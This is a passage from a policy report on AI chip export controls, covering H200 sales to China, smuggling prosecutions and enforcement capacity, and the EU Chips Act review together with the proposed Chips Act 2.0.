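Very few H200 chips went to China at first. On the day the rule became public, Bloomberg Law noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, believed China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Six months later, on 14 July, Kessler told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). His assessment included Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

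Larger deliveries began that summer, after the Chinese government loosened its block on imports. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, another Chinese internet company, had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other companies expected similar shipments. China was approving imports case by case.

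US law keeps licence applications confidential, so the number of chips licensed is known only from press reports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. On these figures, the 20,000 chips the two companies had received were about a tenth of what they were licensed to buy, and 40% of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malta.

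### Selling or denying

In a television interview in July 2025, Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips for itself. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips cannot easily switch to Huawei's. Kessler made the same point when the H200 rule came out, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia and AMD also say that broad restrictions would speed up China's effort to build its own chips and shut American companies out of a large market, whose revenue helps pay for the next generation of products.

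Opponents of the sales argue that China will build its own chip industry as fast as it can whatever the United States sells, and that every H200 delivered in the meantime gives it computing power it would otherwise lack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wants the sales stopped, has focused on Trump's motives. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports her saying that Trump seems willing to do business with Nvidia "regardless of what it does to our country". Nvidia profits from sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so neither company is neutral, but this does not show which of them is right.

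If Lutnick is right that sales keep Chinese buyers dependent, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market should hold up where sales are legal. Mills cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that it will fall from about 40% in 2025 to around 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's reaches about 50%. This seems to count against Lutnick's theory, but American restrictions and Chinese purchasing policy both lower Nvidia's share, and the forecast doesn't separate their effects. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s after Washington had approved them is stronger evidence. Sales can't keep Chinese buyers dependent if their government holds the chips back, and that government had seen the argument Lutnick made on television.

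The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on volume. At roughly $30,000 each, 20,000 H200s bring in about $600 million, under half a percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. China supplied about 13% of that revenue, or $17 billion, so a full return to the market would matter to Nvidia's research budget, but the deliveries up to August 2026 were too small to matter.

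The claim that denying China advanced chips speeds up its own chipmaking is harder to test, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed if China had been free to buy them. The number and quality of chips Huawei produces would be better evidence than its market share, which rises whenever Nvidia's falls, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. The opposing claim, that H200s will help Chinese developers build stronger models, could be tested if developers disclosed which chips they trained on, but they often have reasons not to, especially when they got the chips illegally.

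## Smuggling cases and the enforcement of chip controls (2023–2026)

An eight-chip Nvidia server fits on a pallet and sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so one shipment to a Chinese buyer can earn a smuggler a large profit. The US government has few officials to stop such shipments, so it relies first on sellers to turn down suspicious orders, and then on inspectors abroad and prosecutors at home.

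### From the licence to the courtroom

BIS can first stop a bad sale when a company applies for a licence. It screens applications against internal watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving or refusing them, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. A licence may carry conditions, such as a ban on resale. Officials from the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

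Smugglers rarely apply for licences. They buy from companies that think the sale is lawful, so enforcement depends heavily on how closely those companies check their customers. The red-flag rules require sellers to ask questions when an order looks unusual, but careful smugglers make their orders look normal.

BIS can also send an officer before a sale to check whether the buyer is a real business with a use for the goods. After delivery, an officer can visit the site to confirm that the equipment is there. These checks need the host government's cooperation, which China has often been slow to give. Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS has been able to add the company to its Unverified List, which makes selling to it more cumbersome. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

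BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it reasonably believes the company is acting against US security or foreign policy. It does not need a conviction, so it can act much faster than a court. But the owner can register a new company under another name, and a seller who only compares names with the list will not notice.

Customs officers can detain a shipment with false papers at a US port, but many AI servers never pass through one because manufacturers assemble them in Asia around chips from Taiwan. Foreign customs officers would have to stop those shipments, and most have no duty to enforce American law.

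BIS can fine a company for breaking the rules without proving intent. The maximum fine is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this was too little to deter offenders, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. To obtain a prison sentence, the Justice Department must prove in court that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

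Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that BIS's fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He contrasted this with "anemic" enforcement under Biden, but 2024 was a low baseline. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei.

The large settlements that Kessler listed had little to do with finished AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and BIS fined Cadence $95 million over chip design software. Fines work well against companies with a US business to protect. A front company with a rented office can close before BIS finds it, so the government has relied more on prosecution in chip smuggling cases.

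### Staff, money and officers abroad

The enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) polices exports of all dual-use goods, including those that might reach Russia, and of certain firearms. Its agents had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
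|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | about $190 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | – | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | – | 25 | 65 |

The 2024 figures come from GAO, and the 2026 total comes from the House Appropriations Committee. Kessler gave the enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027. The full 2027 request would pay for 290 more agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

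Congress does not always agree to such requests. For 2026 the administration asked for $303 million, and BIS got $235 million. Support has grown since then. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists $414.2 million for BIS.

BIS had 12 officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It now has 25 to cover the whole world outside the United States. Earlier in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

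BIS may need years to turn a bigger budget into experienced investigators. GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and that the bureau had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

BIS has meanwhile been giving exporters less help. Fines have risen while official training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Staff turnover and a long government shutdown contributed to slower licensing, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Sellers are the first to see most suspicious orders, and a small server dealer who cannot get an answer from BIS has to interpret the red flags alone.

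### Four prosecutions

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar pattern across the main US smuggling cases. A front company buys the hardware from a legitimate supplier, the paperwork names a user who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China.

The smallest case began in Florida in November 2025, when prosecutors charged four people with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a company that did no property business. Prosecutors alleged that the group had sent 400 A100s to China and that agents had stopped two further shipments, of H100s and H200s. Axelbank (2026) reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man pleaded guilty in December 2026.

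A businessman near Houston and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said he had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about seven months. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. This is one of the few cases in which the government is known to have recovered a sizeable share of the goods or money.

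Agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). They say he used false paperwork and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and he faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. No court has ruled on these claims.

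The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two men connected with the company, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown non-working copies after the real servers had left for China. An inspector who only counts machines and reads labels could easily miss the substitution.

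Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that the men misled Super Micro about where the servers were going. The company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Super Micro case expanded on 8 December 2026 to include Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department had been investigating possible diversion by Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

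Super Micro had stopped dealing with Megaspeed in about late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw evaded the block by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through another company, and told him in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. They also allege that Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to hurry their review. If this is true, Super Micro's screening identified the risk, but one of its senior people bypassed the controls.

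The new indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses the three men of diverting servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide who was placing the orders, and one of the companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). US officials believe he is in China.

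According to Gulf News, prosecutors wrote that Megaspeed presents itself as an ordinary cloud business but also helps to divert Nvidia technology to China. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it is conducting an internal investigation. A Justice Department official said in December 2026 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

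Huang had testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but he now told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and they had sold servers to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, he said, but was still looking into companies linked to Megaspeed. He also described new compliance posts and software for locating chips, which some customers might refuse.

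Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them. The legal test is broader, because BIS also counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. Under that test, the more important question is what Nvidia's staff could see in Megaspeed's orders before June 2025, and Huang's testimony did not settle it.

Senator Warren told the hearing that Huang had put national security at risk for profit, and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department will have to answer that question, since it had been investigating Megaspeed for two years. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due before the committee on 17 December (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*). The hearing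 also increased support for new chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on press reports and other public accounts, and used their own judgement to account for undetected smuggling.

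That allowance is the estimate's weak point, because known cases are not a random sample of all smuggling and nobody knows what fraction of shipments the authorities catch. Traders may exaggerate how many chips they can supply, and the same batch may appear in several reports as it passes from dealer to dealer. Since the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, the median is a poor basis for any precise claim about China's computing power.

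The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States blocked the H20. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. If each chip in a finished server costs $40,000 to $60,000, that is roughly 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or up to 100,000 a year at the same pace. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it does not support or repair them.

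Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for schemes that investigators have found. Faisal's total for the four cases is $974 million. This must leave out much of the alleged Super Micro scheme, which prosecutors value at $2.5 billion. At the same prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 40,000 to 60,000 chips. Even if prosecutors prove the whole scheme, and every server was diverted in a single year, this would be less than half of the CNAS median. The lower part of the CNAS range now looks too low for the period since 2024, but the cases cannot confirm the upper part.

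The press has reported much larger sums for Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal found that it had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders destined for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). If suppliers filled those orders and the chips all went to China, the upper part of the CNAS range would be plausible. But the orders may not all have been filled, and Chinese companies could lawfully use chips in data centres outside China, so neither sum measures smuggling.

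### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case involving about $390 million. Officials said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The government has also pointed out that Singapore's large share of Nvidia's sales mostly reflects where customers receive their bills. Less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products delivered there.

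Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. This gives customs officers grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment, though traders who already falsify papers for American suppliers may also falsify them for Malaysian officials.

Taiwan has concentrated on restricting buyers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. The listing could have a large effect because TSMC and many server makers are Taiwanese, but like the American Entity List, it depends on sellers recognising when a listed company is behind an unfamiliar buyer.

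US officials did not think the measures in Singapore and Malaysia were enough. In November 2026 BIS announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to both countries and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a higher risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt. BIS did not publish the evidence for each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The rule will also increase the number of applications to BIS, where licensing has already slowed.

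### Enforcement in Europe

The EU has no counterpart to BIS's enforcement unit. Each member state investigates violations and sets its own penalties, which EU law requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Germany has a specialised federal licensing office, BAFA, while some smaller countries leave licensing to a small unit in a ministry. Customs officers check the licence when the goods leave the EU, often in a different country from the one that issued it, so a smuggler can choose the port with the weakest checks. For example, a server sold in Munich may leave through Rotterdam, where Dutch officers have to recognise that it needs a German licence.

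National authorities share information through a coordination group that has no investigators and cannot bring cases. The European Public Prosecutor's Office mainly handles crimes against the EU's budget. In 2024 the EU adopted common minimum rules on criminal violations of its sanctions, which help authorities act against illegal sales to Russia. The rules do not cover unlicensed sales of AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies, so the penalties for those sales still depend on national law.

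European courts have punished illegal transfers of chip technology. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia. Authorities have had less time to build cases involving AI chips, which got their own entry on the EU's control list only in November 2025.

American officials also enforce US law against European companies. BIS has stationed an officer in Frankfurt, and one of the settlements Kessler listed was with Bosch, the German car parts supplier, which agreed to pay $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software that had reached a company on the US Entity List. For a European company that resells Nvidia chips, a fine from BIS may be larger than any penalty in its own country.

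## Results of the Chips Act and the proposal to replace it (2025–2026)

Two official reviews of the 2023 Chips Act found that it had built research facilities and institutions much faster than factories. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, published *The EU's strategy for microchips* in April 2025. The European Commission reported the results of its own evaluation in June 2026, in a bill that would repeal and replace the act.

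### What the reviews found

The auditors examined the design of the Commission's chip strategy and the progress made in carrying it out. They also compared the goal of a 20% world share by 2030 with the money and projects behind it. They found reasonable progress, but judged the act "very unlikely" to be enough to reach the goal. They made no forecast of their own, but cited the Commission's forecast of July 2024, in which Europe's share rises from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030.

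Money was one reason. The auditors put total spending under the act at about €86 billion up to 2030, twice the original headline figure, but the Commission controlled only about 5% of it. Member states and companies were to supply the rest, and the Commission had no mandate to coordinate national governments' funding. By comparison, the world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion of investment over three years. The auditors also found the act's targets and monitoring unclear, and could not easily tell whether it took account of industry's demand for mainstream chips. They warned that one cancelled project could set back the whole sector because a few large companies account for most of the investment.

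The European Commission reaches similar conclusions in milder language in its evaluation, which covers the period up to November 2025. It says the act has produced five pilot lines, a network of competence centres and an "embryonic" design platform, but that progress in manufacturing "is still at an early stage". It also finds that Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers has not materially decreased, because major projects have been lost or delayed. Within two years, start-ups used up the part of the Chips Fund run by the European Innovation Council. Growing companies still struggle to find private investors, which pushes some of them to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. No one used one of the act's instruments, the consortium with its own legal personality, and the bill drops it.

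Two years is a short time to judge a factory programme, because a large plant takes several years to build and equip. That explains the lack of new output, but the 2030 goal is still in doubt because a plant not yet started will add little by then.

### How Europe's share is measured

The Commission writes that the EU "produces less than 10%" of the world's semiconductors. According to a footnote in the proposal, this figure is based on the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU along the whole supply chain, including design software, machines, materials and packaging. It therefore includes ASML's sales of lithography machines and chips that a German company makes in Malaysia, but not chips that a Taiwanese-controlled company makes in Germany.

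The 20% goal, however, concerns the value of production inside the Union. If Intel, Samsung and TSMC all built large plants in Europe, production there would rise sharply, but the indicator might fall because it tracks the share of European-owned companies. The indicator is a fair measure of how much European firms earn from the industry, but it is of little use for judging how many chips Europe could make in an emergency, which was the original reason for the act.

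Europe's share also depends on the size of the world market, which AI has made grow much faster than European planners assumed. The proposal cites forecasts of just over $1 trillion in world sales for 2026 and $1.6 trillion for 2030. By October 2026, the European Parliament's research service was citing a forecast of $1.51 trillion for 2026 alone, 90% more than the year before. European companies would have to nearly double their sales in one year to keep the share they had. They can't do that with car chips and sensors, because most of the growth is in AI processors and their memory. The research service expects AI-related components to make up more than 70% of the market by 2030.

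### €52 billion or €33 billion

The Commission gives two totals for investment in factories under the act. In the proposal, it reports that governments and companies have committed over €52 billion to production facilities. The other total, over €33 billion, covers first-of-a-kind projects with approved state aid.

Both totals combine public and private money, so neither is the amount of subsidy. The smaller total includes only projects for which the Commission has approved government aid. The larger one covers all "ongoing production facilities" under the second pillar, which can include plants whose aid is still under review or that receive none. This difference in coverage probably explains most of the €19 billion gap, but the proposal gives no breakdown to confirm this.

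The €33 billion is the better guide to what the act's subsidy route has achieved, because each project in it has passed a legal check. But the figure is for planned spending, which companies spread over several years and can still change.

### Dresden and Magdeburg

In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a plant in Dresden that was expected to cost more than €10 billion. TSMC owns 70% of the joint venture building it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Construction began the same month. The partners planned to start production by the end of 2027 and eventually process 480,000 wafers a year.

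The plant had customers before it had walls. Its three European shareholders make or buy chips for cars and industry, and they chose processes that suit those products, at 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres. It is a sensible answer to the shortage of 2021. It will not make anything like an H100, which needs a process several generations newer. (The 16/12-nanometre lines will use non-planar transistors, so the American rule that makes foundries presume such chips are controlled AI chips may apply to designs made in Dresden too.)

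Intel's plan for Magdeburg was much more ambitious. In 2022 the company announced two factories there that would use its most advanced processes. It later raised the planned investment to more than €30 billion, for which the German government promised about €10 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 as its losses grew, and cancelled it in July 2025 together with an assembly plant in Poland. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that Intel had invested "too much, too soon" without adequate demand. Germany had not paid out the aid, so the failed project wasted time but little public money. But the project would have cost almost as much as all the approved first-of-a-kind projects together, which is the risk the auditors had described three months earlier.

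Magdeburg was Europe's only near-term prospect of a leading-edge factory. Even if Intel had built it, the factory would not necessarily have made AI chips, because the main designers of AI chips use TSMC and Intel had trouble winning outside customers for its factories anywhere. A subsidy covering a third of the cost could not solve that problem. The state paid half the cost of the Dresden plant, but the plant also had buyers who owned part of it, and this seems to have mattered more than the difference in aid.

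### Creating demand

The Commission describes the 2023 act as "predominantly supply-driven" and warns that new plants may stand partly idle without reliable buyers. Its proposed replacement, Chips Act 2.0, keeps the three-pillar structure and adds measures to stimulate demand.

The mildest of these would bring buyers and makers together. In a "demand forum", carmakers or cloud companies would say which chips they expect to need, and European suppliers would present what they can offer. "Demand accelerators" would support joint design work. The Chips Joint Undertaking would help public bodies in several countries jointly buy systems containing innovative chips.

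Public procurement is a stronger tool, at least in principle. Starting one year after the law takes effect, a hospital or grid operator buying equipment could ask bidders for a security-of-supply declaration. Each bidder would name the companies that supply the chips in its product, state what proportion of them are "domestic", and explain how it would cope if one of them failed. The buyer could then set requirements based on the answers.

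Two details of the text weaken this considerably. Any such requirement must be "ancillary and non-decisive in the award of the contract", so a bidder with a fragile supply chain and a low price can still win. "Domestic" also covers companies from countries with which the EU has a free trade agreement or a chip partnership, and from every signatory of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not mainland China. A server with Nvidia processors made by TSMC would therefore count as fully domestic. The rule may steer buyers away from Chinese suppliers, but it gives them no reason to choose a European AI chip over an American one.

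If the Commission finds that a supply risk persists, it could make the declaration compulsory for particular kinds of equipment. Buyers could still opt out if only one supplier exists, no suitable bids arrive, or compliance costs too much. They may presume the cost is too high if the cost difference exceeds 25%.

The bill's toughest demand-side power would let the Commission order private companies to hold stocks or to buy a given chip from at least two suppliers. It could do this if it had designated their industry as "risk-prone" and they had ignored the precautions it recommended. Such a rule would have helped carmakers during the Nexperia shortage, but they may well resist it because complying would cost money even in years without a crisis.

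### The link to data centres

The Commission published the bill on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on "technological sovereignty", which also includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes the package's aim as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, AI, cloud services and open-source technology. The cloud bill is meant to bring new data centres to Europe. In theory, their operators' orders for AI chips would give a European chip industry the customers that Magdeburg lacked. The two laws would also coordinate their "grand challenges", large research projects on subjects such as energy-efficient AI chips.

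Data centres that open before 2030 will need chips that no European plant can make, so the cloud bill will probably increase purchases from Nvidia at first. The EU has also made a political pledge to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips. European designers could win some data-centre orders sooner by having TSMC make their chips in Taiwan, which would reduce dependence on American designs but not on Taiwanese factories.

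### A leading-edge plant without a budget

The bill gives "highest priority" to an open foundry in the EU for advanced chips, including AI chips. It would be the first plant in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced three-dimensional packaging and the assembly of processors from several smaller dies (chiplets). It could be one site or a network of several. According to the Commission, pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033, with large-scale production later.

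The foundry would be a "strategic project", a new category for cross-border projects that could receive EU money as well as national aid. Allowing EU money to fund commercial factories would be one of the bill's largest changes.

The bill does not specify who would run the plant. No European company makes leading-edge chips in volume. The Belgian research institute imec hosts a pilot line for processes below 2 nanometres, but producing tens of thousands of good wafers a month is very different from running a research line. The bill generally limits strategic projects to entities established in the Union, though it allows exceptions. A German subsidiary of TSMC or Samsung would seem to qualify without one. An experienced foreign partner would make the project more likely to succeed but would give Europe less control over it.

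The bill also does not say who would pay. Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission gives €20 billion as an illustrative cost for one advanced plant. The bill commits money only for staff and a data-sharing platform, which would receive about €70 million. Funding for strategic projects would come from the European Competitiveness Fund, part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments and Parliament are still negotiating. The Commission writes that it can request the money only "at a later stage".

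### Easier entry for other plants

For ordinary projects, the bill would widen the first-of-a-kind category to include printed circuit boards, specialised materials, assembly and packaging, and the design work that prepares a chip for production. It would also loosen the novelty test, so that a second, similar plant could qualify if Europe needs it to reduce its reliance on imports. A packaging plant is an obvious candidate because Nexperia depended heavily on one Chinese site.

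The proposal would merge the two existing legal statuses for factories into one, called "European semiconductor technology initiative". The Commission would decide on applications within three months instead of six, and national authorities would have to settle all permits within 12 months of a complete application. The Commission estimates that design and permitting take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing regions. Assuming that a year's delay adds 5% to the cost of a project, it puts the extra cost for a €20 billion plant at about €625 million. This is a substantial sum, but far less than the €5 billion in aid that the Dresden plant needed.

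A wider category also makes it easier to subsidise plants that would have been built anyway, or that add to a glut. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first assessment of the proposal in January 2026, partly because it did not make clear how much sovereignty the Commission wanted for each type of chip. The board accepted a revised version in March, but still found its analysis of wasteful spending underdeveloped.

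### The new crisis rules

According to the evaluation, the EU knows too little about its chip supply chains to prepare well for a crisis. The bill would let the Commission require some companies to answer its questions before the crisis stage, but would barely change its emergency powers.

| | 2023 act | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Information before a crisis | Voluntary | Compulsory on request for companies outside the new platform |
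| Information in a crisis | Compulsory | Compulsory, including for platform members |
| Who activates the crisis stage | The Council | The Council |
| Who can receive a priority-rated order | Plants with a special status, and companies that accepted the possibility with public support | The same groups, plus strategic projects |
| Maximum fine for false or late answers | €300,000 | €300,000, now also before a crisis |
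| Maximum penalty for refusing a priority order | 1.5% of daily turnover per working day | The same |

The main new feature is the Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform. Member companies would supply data, which an independent operator would use to build a "digital twin", a computer model of the supply chain. The operator could simulate events such as the closure of a packaging plant and warn members about weak points. Each member would see its own data and anonymous totals for everyone else. The Commission would pay to set up the platform, and members are then supposed to finance it.

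Joining is voluntary for most companies, but production plants that want the new legal status would have to take part. When a disruption threatens, the Commission could put questions to the platform, and the platform's representative would have to report disruptions unprompted. The Commission could also question individual companies, but only those that had not joined. This exemption is the main reward for membership, and it ends when the Council activates the crisis stage. (The memorandum that accompanies the bill states in one passage that compulsory requests are possible only in a crisis. The articles clearly allow them earlier, and lawmakers will need to remove the contradiction.)

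The Commission also plans to publish, by the second quarter of 2027, a blueprint for managing chip crises. It does not need the new law to do so. The blueprint would set out who does what before and during a crisis, drawing on the 2025 simulation exercise. Agreed procedures could save days in a shortage, but officials would still lack any information that companies withhold.

### Can voluntary sharing replace compulsory disclosure?

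There is a good case for the platform. A carmaker often doesn't know which plant packages the chips inside a part it buys from a supplier's supplier, and no single company can find out alone. Companies may tell a neutral operator things they would never tell a regulator, especially if the operator is not allowed to pass them on. Under the bill, the platform can answer requests only from the Commission, unless EU or national law requires it to answer others. A member that gives poor data also gets poorer warnings, which is a better incentive for honesty than a €300,000 fine.

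The exemption is harder to defend. The Commission estimates that answering one of its requests would take a large company up to ten working days, at a cost of about €2,800. Few firms would join a permanent data-sharing scheme to save that amount. Firms might join to keep their figures from officials, but officials would most want figures from the firms that join for that reason.

If the proposed rules had applied in October 2025, Nexperia could not have joined the platform, because only "domestic" companies may join and its owner is Chinese. The Commission could therefore have sent it a compulsory request straight away, which it had no power to do at the time. If the large carmakers and their suppliers had been members, the platform could have reported how many products depended on the plant in Dongguan. But officials also needed to know which companies held stocks and how many days those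 would last, so that they could steer scarce parts to where they were needed most. Competition law restricts the exchange of such details between rivals, and the Commission describes the platform as a place for aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive. The Commission could not have asked the carmakers directly, because as members they would have been exempt from such requests.

Companies that join the platform would lose their exemption if the Council declared a crisis, but the bill keeps the old definition of a crisis, which was already an obstacle in 2025. In a shortage as serious as the Nexperia one, the Commission could therefore compel answers from companies outside the platform but would get only totals from its members.

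Voluntary sharing can probably replace mandatory disclosure for mapping the supply chain in normal times, when totals are enough and companies have their own reasons to take part, but it can't in a shortage. Lawmakers could fix most of the problem by letting the Commission question a member directly whenever the platform's answer is not specific enough. This would make membership slightly less attractive, though companies that value the warnings would still have a reason to join. Even as drafted, the bill would give the Commission more information than the 2023 act does.

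### Reactions and the state of the bill

In September 2025, before the Commission proposed a new act, ministers from all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a stronger Chips Act 2.0. Agreeing on how to pay for it is more difficult, because all member states contribute to the EU budget but those that host large plants gain the most from EU money for factories.

Industry broadly welcomed the bill. The Global Electronics Association applauded it, according to Read's *Global Electronics Association Commends the European Commission for Strengthening Technological Sovereignty*. In *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA) asks for chip funding that the EU cannot divert to other purposes, in both the next research programme and the Competitiveness Fund. It wants more funding than the new act's own measures would need.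 It also objects to rigid limits on moving publicly funded technology between branches of the same company. Such limits would be costly for its members, which work across borders, but a government that pays for a technology has an interest in keeping it from moving abroad.

In Parliament, the bill went to the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. The centre-right EPP, the largest political group, arranged a hearing to discuss the chip and cloud bills with EU institutions and industry, according to the EPP Group's announcement, *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future*. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), published on 20 November, found that the Commission's impact assessment set no operational objectives and dealt only briefly with how the bill fits other EU policies. The missing objectives repeat a fault that the auditors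 found in the first act, whose unclear targets made progress hard to judge.

Parliament and the Council must each adopt a position and then agree on a common text. The first act took about nineteen months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the new one would take effect in January 2028, and public buyers could start asking for supply declarations in 2029. The bill's research arm draws on the current EU budget, which ends in December 2027, so on that timetable it would depend from the start on a budget not yet agreed.

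## Foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power (2026)

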